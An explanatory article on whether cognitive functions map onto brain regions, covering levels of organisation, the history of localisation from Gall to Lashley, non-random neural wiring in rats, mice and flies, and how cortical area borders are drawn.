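# Do cognitive functions map onto brain regions and circuits? Levels of organisation in brains and artificial neural networks

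## Levels of organisation and what it means for a region to have a function

Cognitive functions are the things a brain does that let an animal perceive, remember, decide, plan or speak. Physicians and scientists have tried for more than two centuries to match them with parts of the brain. For example, textbooks now pair vision with the back of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), fear with the amygdala, and speech with Broca's area in the left frontal lobe. Localisation is the claim that a function depends on one identifiable part of the brain. Some neuroscientists instead assign functions to networks of cooperating regions, and others think functions are spread over so much tissue that listing the parts involved would explain little. Researchers who study artificial neural networks (computer programs made of many simple, connected units) similarly ask which units a trained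 network uses for which task.

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "Part" can mean anything from a molecule to half a brain, and saying that a region "does" something can mean several different things.

### From molecules to the whole brain

The table shows what happens at each level of organisation when a person looks at a line on a page and says which way it tilts. A level is a scale at which parts make up a larger whole. The sizes are approximate and mostly apply to humans and monkeys.

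| Level | Approximate size | Contribution to judging the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | 10 nanometres (a receptor protein) | The receptor opens when a chemical signal binds to it and lets charged atoms into the cell |
| Synapse | 1 micrometre | The junction passes a signal from one neuron to the next |
| Neuron | 10–20 micrometres for the cell body, far more with its branches | The cell fires most when a line has one particular tilt |
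| Local circuit | Up to about 1 millimetre | Neighbouring neurons excite and inhibit one another, which sharpens the preference |
| Column or nucleus | Columns 0.05–1 millimetre wide; nuclei up to about a centimetre | A column groups cells that prefer the same tilt; a nucleus, a compact cluster of neurons deep in the brain, relays signals from the eye |
| Region | One to several centimetres | The primary visual cortex covers the whole field of view |
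| Brain network | 10 centimetres or more | Visual, parietal and frontal regions together turn the sight into a judgement |
| Whole brain | About 15 centimetres | The person answers |

Even the middle levels of organisation can contain many cells and connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. It also reports the activity of around 75,000 neurons there, recorded while the mouse watched natural and artificial scenes.

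The column is the least well established level in the table. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who pioneered recording from the visual cortex, found that neurons' preferred line tilt rotates through 180 degrees about every 0.5 to 1 millimetre across the cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that they coined the term "hypercolumn" for a unit with one full set of tilts and one column for each eye, and inferred that 2 to 3 millimetres of cortex hold all the machinery needed for one patch of the visual field. Some anatomists favour a smaller unit, the minicolumn, with 80 to 100 neurons. *The fractal brain* notes that minicolumns vary in size and composition, and reviews evidence against any direct match between such anatomical units and functional ones. Mice and rats also have neurons that prefer particular tilts, but these neurons are intermingled rather than arranged in orderly columns.

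The table's rows are ordered by the relation of part to whole, and a brain function need not involve every row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes levels in the life sciences generally in the same way. For the philosopher William Wimsatt, one kind of thing is at a higher level than another if things of the first kind consist of things of the second. Carl Craver, also a philosopher, has a stricter condition, that a part belongs to a lower level of a mechanism only if it contributes to what the mechanism does. On Craver's account, a neuron that responded to colour alone would not be a component of the mechanism for judging tilt, even if it were in the middle of the primary visual cortex.

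The table does not show that levels in Craver's sense exist only within one mechanism. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a column in the visual cortex is at a higher or lower level than a filtering unit in the kidney, whatever their sizes. A mechanism also depends on how its parts are arranged. If someone shuffled all the cells of the visual cortex, its weight would stay the same, because weight is just the sum of the parts' weights, but it could no longer detect tilt.

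The philosopher John Bickle has argued that we can explain behaviour directly at the lowest level, by changing a molecule and observing a change in behaviour. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, reply that molecular events give at best a partial explanation, because they matter only within particular neural structures. The reply seems right for the tilted line. The same receptor sits at synapses all over the brain, so we need the intermediate levels to explain why blocking it disturbs sight in one place and hearing in another.

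### Marr's levels are something else

The word "level" has a second use in this field that is easily confused with the first. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr, who built computational models of seeing, complained that neuroscientists were collecting facts about how parts of the nervous system operate without coming much closer to understanding how it works. He proposed studying any such system at three levels of analysis. The level of computational theory concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute in its surroundings. The level of representation and algorithm concerns the procedure it uses, and the level of implementation concerns how physical material carries out that procedure.

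For the tilted line, the computation is to recover an angle from a pattern of light. One could do this by laying a long, narrow template over the image at many angles, measuring the contrast along each, and picking the angle with the most contrast. Neurons could implement this procedure if, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed, a cell in the cortex took its inputs from cells that respond to small patches of the visual field lying in a row. A phone can run the same procedure on a silicon chip.

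Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same system, not a series of smaller and smaller parts. His three questions apply at any row of the table, so one can ask what a synapse computes as well as what a region computes. Marr also thought that none of the three kinds of answer could replace the others. Boone and Piccinini object to the division of labour that many cognitive scientists built on such schemes, in which psychology studied the functions and neuroscience the hardware, each without much regard for the other. They think there are many levels of mechanism and that cognition does not belong exclusively to any one of them.

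### Four claims in one sentence

"Function" is just as slippery. The review *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) points out that neuroscientists use the word, often without notice, for an ability of the whole person (speaking), for an operation within that ability (retrieving a word), and for what a piece of brain contributes. When someone says that region R does F, the sentence may assert any of these:

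1. R is active while the person does F.
2. R is necessary for F, so that F fails without it.
3. Stimulating R produces F.
4. R performs a certain computation, which the speaker can state, and F needs that computation.

A lift in an office building shows how a part can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Let F be taking people to the floor they want. The lamp above the door lights up whenever the lift moves, but the lift still runs when the bulb is dead, so the lamp is only active during F. The mains cable is necessary because the lift stops without it, but it computes nothing about floors. Pressing the call button in the lobby brings the lift, but people on other floors could still call it if someone removed that button. A controller computes which floor comes next. If the lift has two controllers and either can run it alone, each performs the computation but neither is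 necessary. Sending random current into one of them would probably not take anyone to another floor.

Most researchers want to establish the claim about computation. The other claims are easier to test and serve as evidence for it, but the lift example shows why this inference can fail.

It is also easy to choose the wrong F. The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to choose between a brighter and a darker path in a test box, then destroyed their visual cortex, the area at the back of the cortex where signals from the eyes arrive. The rats lost the habit, but *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (Lashley, 1930) reports that other tests showed they could still see differences in brightness. They also relearned the habit with practice, and rats with larger injuries needed more of it. The visual cortex was therefore necessary for the habit as trained, but not for seeing brightness.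 Someone who had relied only on the box test would have assigned the wrong function to it.

### How parts and functions might line up

If researchers agreed on a list of regions and a list of functions, the two lists could match in four ways. The name of each way puts regions before functions.

In a one-to-one mapping, the purest form of localisation, each region has one function that no other region shares. In a one-to-many mapping, one region serves several functions, as when the same patch of cortex takes part in both speech and hand movement. Neuroscientists who speak of "neural reuse" expect this to be common.

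Several regions can share one function, a many-to-one mapping, in two ways. Each region may do part of the work, which is how network theorists usually think of language or attention, and then damage to any of them should impair the function. Or each region may be able to perform the whole function alone. Biologists call this degeneracy, the ability of different structures to produce the same function, and it implies that damage to one region may cause no visible impairment.

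Many-to-many mapping combines the last two arrangements, so regions serve several functions and functions draw on several regions. The 2022 review on context-sensitive explanation argues for a strong version, in which the task changes what a region computes and even what counts as a region. Its evidence comes from recovery after injury and from regions that change their responses.

Whether a region maps onto one function or many can depend on how finely the functions are described. If a region is active in reading, arithmetic and tool use, the mapping looks one-to-many. A defender of localisation can answer that the region performs a single operation that all three tasks need, such as keeping items in order. Several neuroscientists have recommended redescribing regions in this way, which is reasonable as long as the new description still rules something out. "Keeps items in order" meets this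 condition because it predicts that damage to the region will cause trouble with sequences but not with single items. "Integrates information" could describe any region, so a one-to-one mapping based on such labels is little support for localisation.

### From Gall to Lashley

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, proposed the first famous version of the one-to-one view around 1800. He listed 27 faculties, including memory for words, destructiveness and physical love, and assigned each its own organ in the brain. He supposed that a strong faculty had a large organ, which pushed out the skull, so a person's character could be read from the bumps on their head. To find each organ, he looked for people with a striking gift or weakness and felt their heads for a matching bump or hollow. But the skull does not follow the brain's shape that closely, and cases chosen this way could be used to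 support nearly any claim. His more general proposal, that different parts of the brain do different mental work, outlasted his skull readings.

Its best-known early opponent was the French physiologist Pierre Flourens. When he sliced away a pigeon's cerebral hemispheres layer by layer, its sight and hearing weakened with each cut until both were gone. He concluded in 1824 that perception, memory and will occupy the hemispheres as a single undivided faculty. He did localise functions on a coarser scale, assigning movement to the cerebellum at the back of the brain and the vital functions to the medulla at its base.

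Tizard argues in *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* that the pigeon could not support Flourens's conclusion, because he certainly cut away more than the hemispheres, and infection and swelling must have spread the damage. The same applies to a frog that threw itself against one obstacle twenty times after losing both hemispheres, because a frog that loses them in clean surgery is hardly disabled. Tizard thinks Flourens mainly wanted to refute Gall. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* disputes this familiar story and traces the experiments to an older question about which nervous structures respond to irritation. Flourens's theory suited a generation that thought of the mind as a unity, and it remained orthodox for some forty years.

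In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost his speech and announced that the centre for speech lay in the left frontal lobe. The German physician Carl Wernicke knew of patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly. In 1874 he proposed that language has no single centre and arises from simpler operations working together, such as storing the sounds of words in one region and the movements of speech in another, with nerve fibres connecting them. Wernicke was still localising functions, but he localised these operations rather than whole abilities. His theory therefore predicted, as Gall's could not, that cutting the fibres would disturb speech even if both regions survived.

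By the end of the century most physiologists thought along these lines, partly because of their assumptions. Tizard's best example is Hermann Munk, who accepted in 1890, much as Flourens had, that the more cortex an animal loses, the more its intelligence suffers, wherever the loss occurs. Flourens had taken this as proof of a single faculty, but Munk thought it proved the opposite, because he believed that intelligence arises from many separately located images and that every injury destroys some of them.

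In the work behind his *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Lashley ran fifty rats through mazes before and after destroying parts of the cortex, and after they died he worked out how much tissue each had lost. The rats got worse roughly in proportion to the size of the injury, wherever in the cortex it was. He concluded that any part of the cortex can serve a function such as running a maze as well as any other (equipotentiality), and that an animal learns faster and more accurately the more cortex it has left (mass action). In a complex maze, any injury to more than about 15 per cent of the cortex did serious harm, while rats in a simple maze could lose up to half without effect.

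Lashley accepted that the cortex is specialised, calling this "an indisputable fact", although people sometimes remember him as denying localisation altogether. The brightness habit vanished only after damage to the visual cortex. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley distinguished abilities that depend on one area in an all-or-nothing way from abilities that decline with the extent of the injury. Lashley claimed that the more complex abilities belong to the second group.

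The maze results do not prove even that. Walter Hunter and Ivan Pavlov pointed out that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. Suppose each kind of cue has its own area of cortex. Let area i have size aᵢ, let losing all of it add wᵢ errors, and let the injury destroy an amount dᵢ of it. If the errors simply add up, the total is

w₁(d₁/a₁) + w₂(d₂/a₂) + w₃(d₃/a₃) + …

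If each area's importance for running the maze is proportional to its size, so that wᵢ = k·aᵢ for some constant k, this reduces to k(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …). The number of errors then depends only on how much tissue is lost in total, so even a thoroughly specialised brain would show mass action and look equipotential.

The strongest part of Lashley's case is his answer to the sensory explanation. Blinding trained rats did not disturb the maze habit, but destroying the visual cortex abolished it, even in rats that had been blind throughout their training. The visual cortex must therefore have contributed something other than sight, which counts against the simplest version of the sensory explanation. But this does not show that the whole cortex works as a unit. The results fit equipotentiality no better than they fit a one-to-many mapping, in which the visual cortex serves both sight and some other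 operation useful in mazes.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Tizard describes one by Finley, who removed about 10 per cent of the cortex within the visual area and found that the rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal animals. This is only limited evidence against Lashley, since he saw serious harm in a complex maze only when the damage exceeded 15 per cent. Pickett's results are harder to reconcile with his view. In blind rats that had to rely on the feel of their movements, damage towards the front of the cortex caused some loss of the habit and damage to the visual area caused little, so the location of the damage did matter in these animals.

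Liggieri's *The Influence of “Background Theories”* (2026) quotes a 1933 letter in which the primatologist Robert Yerkes urged Lashley to confine one of his generalisations to rats until someone had studied other species properly. Lashley agreed and admitted that he often caught himself generalising this way. By 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he held that memories were located within functional areas of the cortex and distributed inside those areas.

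Lashley doubted most of all that particular connections between neurons matter much. In the 1930 paper, he imagined slicing off the cortex, turning it back to front and letting the severed fibres join up at random. He expected that the subject would behave much as before, perhaps after some re-education, whereas the theories of the time predicted chaos.

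## Why the wiring of neurons is not random

Lashley's back-to-front cortex could work as before only if it hardly matters which neuron connects to which. A first check on that idea is whether real wiring differs from wiring laid down by chance. Neurons can be connected by chance in many ways, so researchers specify a null model, a rule that produces the pattern expected by chance. They call the wiring non-random if it departs from that pattern by more than sampling error could explain. The same wiring can be non-random under one null model and consistent with chance under another.

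### Two-way connections in rat cortex

The simplest null model is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which every possible connection exists with the same probability p, independently of the others. Connections between neurons have a direction, so neuron A may connect to neuron B without B connecting to A. If p is 0.1, connections should run both ways in 1 per cent of pairs (0.1 × 0.1), one way only in 18 per cent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and neither way in 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9).

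In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) compared this model with connections measured in slices of visual cortex from young rats. They attached fine glass pipettes to up to four neurons at a time, made one neuron fire, and looked for a small voltage change in the others. All the neurons were large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex's six layers. The team found 931 of 8,050 possible connections, which gives p = 0.116. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from this value.

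| Type of pair | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 3,148 | 3,312 |
| One-way | 823 | 495 |
| Two-way | 54 | 218 |

Pairs of neurons connected in both directions were four times as common as the model predicts. If one neuron connected to another, the second connected back 47 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 12 per cent.

Song and colleagues then looked for motifs, small patterns of connection that occur more often than the null model predicts. Because a group of three neurons might look unusual merely for containing a two-way pair, they used a stricter model that kept the measured proportions of one-way and two-way pairs but combined the pairs at random. Several densely connected triplets were still more common than this model predicted. Roughly, if neurons A and B are connected and so are B and C, A and C are several times more likely than chance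 to be connected. Strong connections clustered even more than weak ones, and the strongest 17 per cent accounted for about half of the total synaptic strength.

Perin, Berger and Markram (2011), in *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups*, found a simple rule behind such clusters. The probability that two pyramidal neurons connect rises in proportion to the number of neighbours they share. Each group contains a few dozen neurons, which are usually more than 100 micrometres apart, so several groups can occupy the same space. Because the pattern was similar in different animals, they inferred that it does not depend on individual experience. This does not necessarily follow, since one learning rule could produce the same statistics in animals with quite different experiences.

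The excess of two-way pairs has a less exciting possible explanation. Suppose a quarter of all pairs have a 0.4 chance of connecting in each direction and the rest never connect. The average is still 0.1, but the expected share of two-way pairs is 0.25 × 0.4² = 4 per cent, four times the Erdős–Rényi figure, although no neuron in this example "returns" a connection. In general,

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p,

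so any unevenness in p that applies equally in both directions produces extra two-way pairs. *Nonrandom network connectivity comes in pairs* makes this argument, and also points to a patch of mouse cortex serving a single whisker, where researchers found no excess within the layers. Song and colleagues had checked the obvious sources of unevenness: the distance between neurons, damage from slicing, and the animals' ages. None explained the result. They accepted that hidden subtypes of neuron might, and in that case the wiring would still be non-random, but because certain kinds of cell prefer one another.

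### Layers, maps and short connections

Some of the order is visible without counting connections. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level*, used gene activity to map more than 25 million neurons in the macaque cortex, and found over three-quarters of them in distinct clusters. Layers differ in their connections as well as their cells. In sensory areas, layer 4 receives most of the signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, while the layer 5 cells that Song and colleagues recorded send signals to structures below the cortex. Neurons are also generally more likely to connect with others in their own layer than with those in other layers.

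The cortex also contains maps. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals, via the thalamus, to neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex, and there is a similar map of the skin further forward in the cortex. In cats and monkeys, the columns that Hubel and Wiesel studied form a second map over the map of the visual field, showing which tilt of line neurons respond to most strongly.

Maps keep connections short, because neurons that handle neighbouring parts of the scene need to exchange signals often. Short connections matter because the brain is crowded. *Adaptive rewiring* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections, and connecting every neuron to every other would take about 50 million times as many. *Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* reports that within a local patch of cortex, the probability of a connection falls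 with distance, with a length constant of 150 to 300 micrometres. If the decay is exponential, the probability drops to 37 per cent of its value over each such distance.

Distance alone can explain many features of the wiring between brain regions. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology and reveals functionally relevant properties of the Drosophila projectome* tested a model of the fruit fly's brain in which connections become exponentially rarer with length. At the level of regions, the model correctly predicted most of the features that might otherwise look like special design, including two-way links, clustering and triangular motifs. It underestimated the number of large groups in which every region connects to every other, the biggest of which has 43 of the brain's 75 regions. Triangular motifs between fly brain regions are therefore weak evidence of anything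 beyond short wiring, but the large groups need further explanation.

### The whole brain of a fly

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presents one for the fruit fly *Drosophila*, whose brain has around 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. With a complete map, researchers can measure the structure of the whole network instead of estimating it from samples.

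They often use two measures. The clustering coefficient, C, is the probability that two neurons that both connect to a third also connect to each other, ignoring direction. The path length, L, is the smallest number of connections one must cross to get from one neuron to another, averaged over all pairs. A regular lattice, where each neuron connects only to its neighbours, has high clustering but long paths. An Erdős–Rényi graph has short paths and very little clustering. A small-world network has the high clustering of the first and the short paths of the second, and a lattice turns into one if someone rewires just a few of its connections at random. The usual score compares both measures with a random graph of the same size and density:

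S = (C / C_random) ÷ (L / L_random)

*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a small-worldness coefficient of 141 for the fly brain. This is the network's clustering relative to a random network (0.0463 / 0.0003), divided by its average path length relative to a random network (3.91 / 3.57). The coefficient is 3.21 for the roundworm *C. elegans* and 98.1 for the internet.

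The fly's brain is clearly a small world, but comparing its small-world coefficient of 141 with the worm's 3.21 is misleading. The two brains have similar clustering coefficients, and most of the difference arises because each is divided by the clustering coefficient of an Erdős–Rényi random graph. In such a graph, that coefficient equals the probability that two neurons are connected, which is tiny in a brain as large and sparse as the fly's.

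Lin and colleagues counted 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses among 127,978 neurons, or 0.016 per cent of the possible connections. When one neuron connects to another, the chance of a connection back is 13.8 per cent, more than 800 times what the Erdős–Rényi model predicts. That model is a weak comparison because it treats all pairs as equally likely to connect, while neurons at opposite ends of the brain rarely do. Fewer than 3 per cent of pairs lie within 50 micrometres of each other, yet these pairs account for over 71 per cent of connections. The team therefore tried two stricter null models. One keeps each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but shuffles its partners, and the other makes nearby neurons more likely to connect. The real brain had more two-way connections and more clustering than either model. The distance model had only two zones, near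 and far, so a finer one might account for more of the difference.

The fly and the rat both have an excess of two-way pairs, but the pairs differ. In the rat, Song and colleagues recorded only neurons that excite one another. In the fly, the most common two-way pair joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, and mutually exciting pairs are rarer than expected from the mix of neurotransmitters. Mutual excitation tends to keep activity going, while an inhibitory connection back tends to damp it. We therefore cannot infer what a motif does from how common it is.

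### Neurons with similar responses

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) studied how neurons' connections relate to what they respond to. They used the MICrONS dataset, the cubic millimetre of mouse brain described earlier, and traced the outgoing connections of 148 neurons to 4,811 partners. To measure how similarly two neurons respond, they trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity, then showed this "digital twin" 250 video clips and correlated the predicted responses. They had checked in other mice that these correlations matched those between real responses.

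Neurons connect where the axon (output fibre) of one passes the dendrites (input branches) of another. If neurons that respond similarly happen to send their axons to the same places, they will connect more often even if synapses form indiscriminately. To account for this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it. The partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's own. The unconnected neurons near the axon, in turn, responded more like the neuron than those elsewhere in the same region did. An axon is therefore more likely to pass near neurons that respond like its own, and more likely to form synapses with them when it does. This held within and between visual areas.

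The digital twin also separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons ran near dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. But generally, only similarity in what the neurons respond to affected whether axons formed synapses with the dendrites they passed.

In the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, connected neurons preferred lines of similar tilt, as earlier studies had found. But their unconnected neighbours did too, probably because that small patch of cortex happened to favour some tilts over others. Without those neighbours as a control, the team could have mistaken this local bias for a wiring rule.

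Some of the effects are very small. The correlation between two neurons' similarity and the size of the synapse joining them was 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in size. All the data come from a single mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) found the same preference for similar partners using a different measure of similarity, but it used data from the same mouse.

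Ding and colleagues also trained an artificial neural network to classify images, and during training it developed the same preference for connections between similar units. Removing these connections hurt its performance more than removing equally strong connections at random. Lashley's view that particular connections hardly matter would therefore be wrong for that network. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment in the mouse.

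### How the order arises

A genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so simpler processes must produce most of this order. Chemical gradients produce some of it early in development. For instance, axons growing from different parts of the retina to the midbrain carry different amounts of receptor for a repellent molecule. The molecule's concentration rises smoothly across the target, so the axons stop at different points and form a rough map of the retina.

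Activity then refines the connections, and it begins before the animal has seen anything. Medical Xpress (2024) reports work combining theory and experiment, which found that patterns of activity in the early cortex arise because active cells excite their close neighbours and suppress those further away. Similar mathematics describes the spots on some fish. *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites* (Kirchner and Gjorgjieva, 2021) presents a model in which spontaneous activity strengthens neighbouring synapses that tend to be active together. The model reproduces how synapses cluster by preferred tilt in ferrets and by position in the visual field in mice.

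The two-way pairs in rat cortex are harder to explain. The synapses that Song and colleagues studied strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaken when it fires just after. If two neurons connect both ways, the same pair of firings should strengthen one connection and weaken the other, so this rule predicts too few two-way pairs. The order of firing matters less when both cells fire more than 50 times a second, which might explain the discrepancy, but Song and colleagues left that question open. In *Plasticity-Driven Self-Organization under Topological Constraints*, Miner and Triesch (2016) simulated a slice of layer 5 in which a few simple biological rules interact, and argued that these rules can account for several of the non-random features together.

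The uneven strength of connections may need even less explanation. Suppose each episode of learning multiplies a connection's strength by some random factor F. After n episodes the strength is

wₙ = w₀ × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

and its logarithm is a sum of many random terms. Such sums tend towards a bell curve, so the strengths themselves follow a lognormal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. That is close to what Song and colleagues measured. A pattern can depart from one null model because a different random process produced it.

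Smooth gradients may also produce brain parts with sharp borders. Grid cells, which help animals navigate, each fire at regularly spaced spots that form a triangular grid as an animal moves around. The cells fall into modules, and the spacing jumps from one module to the next, typically by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a 2025 model by Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete that produces modules without a gene switching on at each border. In their model, which they call peak selection, a property of the cells changes gradually along one dimension of the tissue while neighbouring cells compete with one another. The cells then sort themselves into modules with clear boundaries. If the tissue is larger, the modules grow and their number stays the same.

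The model predicts that there may be no gene or intrinsic cell property that changes abruptly where the grid spacing does, so finding one could refute it. Until someone has searched thoroughly, the model shows only that the brain could form modules this way, not that it does. The model also implies that the genome need not specify a sharp border between two parts of the brain for one to form.

### Connectivity fingerprints

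A region's connectivity fingerprint is the pattern of its connections to the rest of the brain. If a region's function depends on what input it receives and where it sends its output, we should be able to learn something about that function from its fingerprint. Researchers also use fingerprints to draw the borders between brain areas. The review *Connectivity Fingerprints* describes a study of the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The researchers estimated the fibre connections of each point in the patch from brain scans, and could use one person's connections to predict which points would respond to faces in that person.

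Hiersche, Saygin and Osher (2026), in *Connectivity and function are coupled across cognitive domains throughout the brain*, looked for the same relationship across 33 mental functions, from vision to arithmetic and memory. They used existing scans of 1,018 people at rest to measure connectivity, defined as how closely the activity at each point on the brain's surface rose and fell with the average activity of each of 89 regions. They then averaged these measurements across people. The activation maps came from NeuroQuery, a tool that combines results from thousands of published studies into one typical map for each search term. For each function and each of 82 regions, they used regression to predict the activation map from a weighted sum of the connection strengths.

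The median R², the share of variation in activation that the regression accounted for, was 0.89. It was high in all 33 domains, and slightly higher for memory and executive functions (such as planning and holding back a response) than for the senses. However, the regressions were fitted to these same maps, and did not predict new maps or any individual's activation. The study also measured connectivity as correlated activity, which can arise between two regions that share an input but have no direct connection. The results therefore don't show that functions can be read off a wiring diagram.

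Hiersche and colleagues compared their results with a null model, in which they shuffled the activation values among the points of each region and fitted the regressions again. In most groups of functions, the best 1 per cent of shuffled fits reached an R² of about 0.46 or more. In the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, they reached 0.77, against 0.88 for the real data. Shuffling also destroys the smoothness of a brain map, which makes the null model easier to beat, because neighbouring points usually have similar activation and similar connectivity. A null model that kept the maps smooth would be a fairer test. The study of the face area used fewer functions but is better evidence, because it predicted differences within real people.

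### Random wiring in the mushroom body

Some wiring does look random, such as that in the fly's mushroom body, a brain structure that learns which smells go with reward or punishment. According to *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*, smell signals are first sorted into 54 channels, most of which serve a single type of receptor. About 150 neurons then carry the signals to some 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain.

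In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found that each combined a different and apparently random set of channels. Knowing some of a cell's inputs did not help predict the rest. The wiring was not entirely random, because different classes of Kenyon cell seemed to favour different channels. But it differs greatly from the ring of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing, where a cell's connections depend on its place in the ring. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* (2020), Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues described the inputs as highly variable from fly to fly and found that flies can learn from arbitrary patterns of input.

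Random wiring helps the fly learn about each smell separately, including smells that none of its ancestors met. If each cell took input from seven different channels, there would be about 177 million possible combinations, so 2,000 cells wired at random would hardly ever share one. Different smells therefore activate different sets of cells.

Kenyon cells respond differently in flies with different wiring. But Mittal, Gupta and colleagues found that the output neurons that receive their signals respond much alike in every fly, even without learning (*Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, 2020). Each output neuron combines signals from many Kenyon cells, and the totals come out similar, much as two large opinion polls give similar results even though they sample different people.

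The inputs to individual cells in the mushroom body follow no discernible plan and differ from fly to fly, much as in Lashley's imagined experiment. Yet the mushroom body as a whole has a well-established role in learning about smells, so its function can be localised at the level of the structure.

### Order without localisation

Wiring can also be orderly without giving different functions separate places. A perfect lattice is about as far from random as a network can get, but every neuron in it has the same kind of connections. If the neurons were also all the same type of cell, any patch could do the work of any other, which is what Lashley meant by equipotentiality. Real cortex has some of this regularity. In *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex and Its Role in Network Communication*, the proportion of two-way connections between regions was 0.51, compared with 0.15 in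 randomised networks and 0.60 in a lattice built to keep connections short. Saving wire is a good reason for a brain to have this kind of order, whether or not its functions are localised.

Connections can also spread a function across the brain. In the fly, 93 per cent of neurons belong to a single set in which each can reach every other by following connections in the direction signals travel, in an average of only 4.4 steps. When Lin and colleagues removed neurons from this network, starting with the best connected, it did not split into left and right halves until about 60 per cent were gone. A signal that starts in one region could therefore influence almost any other. Whether it does depends on facts that a wiring diagram leaves out. The review *Connectomes* (2026) points out that the number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength and does not indicate whether it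 excites or inhibits, and that even a corrected diagram omits the chemicals that change how neurons respond from moment to moment.

The strongest evidence for ordered wiring concerns simple properties, such as the visual features that excite a neuron. The fact that neurons with similar preferences connect does not show whether recognising a friend or planning a route depends on one region. Even clearly separated modules might share such a task. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) controlled how separate the modules were in small artificial networks, and found that modular structure does not in general guarantee that the modules take on different functions.

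## How the borders of brain areas are drawn

Béna and Goodman knew where each module ended because they had built the networks, but researchers studying a brain have to find the borders. In *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex*, Van Essen and Glasser (2018) define a cortical area as a patch that differs reliably from its neighbours in at least one of four respects: the arrangement of its cells and fibres, its connections, the sensory map it contains, or its activity. The primary visual cortex (V1) differs from its neighbours in all four. For many areas the evidence is less complete, and different criteria do not always give the same border.

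### Cells and fibres

Korbinian Brodmann, a German anatomist, stained thin slices of brain so that the cell bodies showed up under a microscope, and drew a border wherever their size, density or layering changed. His 1909 map has 47 human areas by Van Essen and Glasser's count, and researchers and clinicians still use it as a standard reference, according to the magazine Nautilus. V1, Brodmann's area 17, is the easiest area to see because one of its layers contains a dense band of fibres that stops abruptly at the border with V2.

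Most changes are subtler, and anatomists who judged them by eye disagreed. Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas found 107 areas by looking at cell bodies, while Cécile and Oskar Vogt found about 200 by looking at myelin, the fatty insulation around many axons. Since the late 1990s, some anatomists have used computers to measure how the layering changes along a slice and put borders where it changes most. These borders are easier to reproduce, but they are still unreliable where a slice cuts through a fold at a slant. The method also requires a dead brain, so nobody can go on to test what its areas respond to.

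### Connections, sensory maps and activity

In animals, anatomists trace connections by injecting a substance that travels along axons, and draw a border where the pattern of connections changes. In living people, researchers must use MRI. Some use correlated activity at rest, as Hiersche and colleagues did, while others use diffusion MRI, which estimates the paths of fibre bundles from how water moves along them. Both groups draw the border where the connectivity fingerprint changes sharply from one point to the next.

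Van Essen and Glasser distrust fibre estimates for drawing borders, because the brain's folds bias where the fibres appear to end. Diffusion measured within the cortex also helps little. In *Using diffusion MRI to discriminate areas of cortical grey matter*, a classifier could not properly separate V1 from V2, although that border is very sharp under a microscope.

Sensory maps, where they exist, show borders more precisely. As an electrode moves across V1 towards V2, the spot in the visual field that excites the neurons moves closer to the vertical midline. Once the electrode crosses into V2, the spot moves away again, so the border lies at the reversal. The maps are harder to read beyond V2. Extensive recordings in three owl monkeys led to a chart of 24 visual areas, but one area lacked a clear map of the upper visual field in one of the animals. Other researchers have grouped some of the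 same pieces of map into different areas.

The fourth criterion is activity during a task. Many researchers use functional localisers, which are short tests that find the parts of each person's brain that respond more to one condition than to another. They outline every point where the difference is statistically significant. With more data, more points reach significance, so the outlined area can grow even though the brain has not changed. Van Essen and Glasser recommend drawing the border where the response changes most steeply, a location that is more consistent between datasets.

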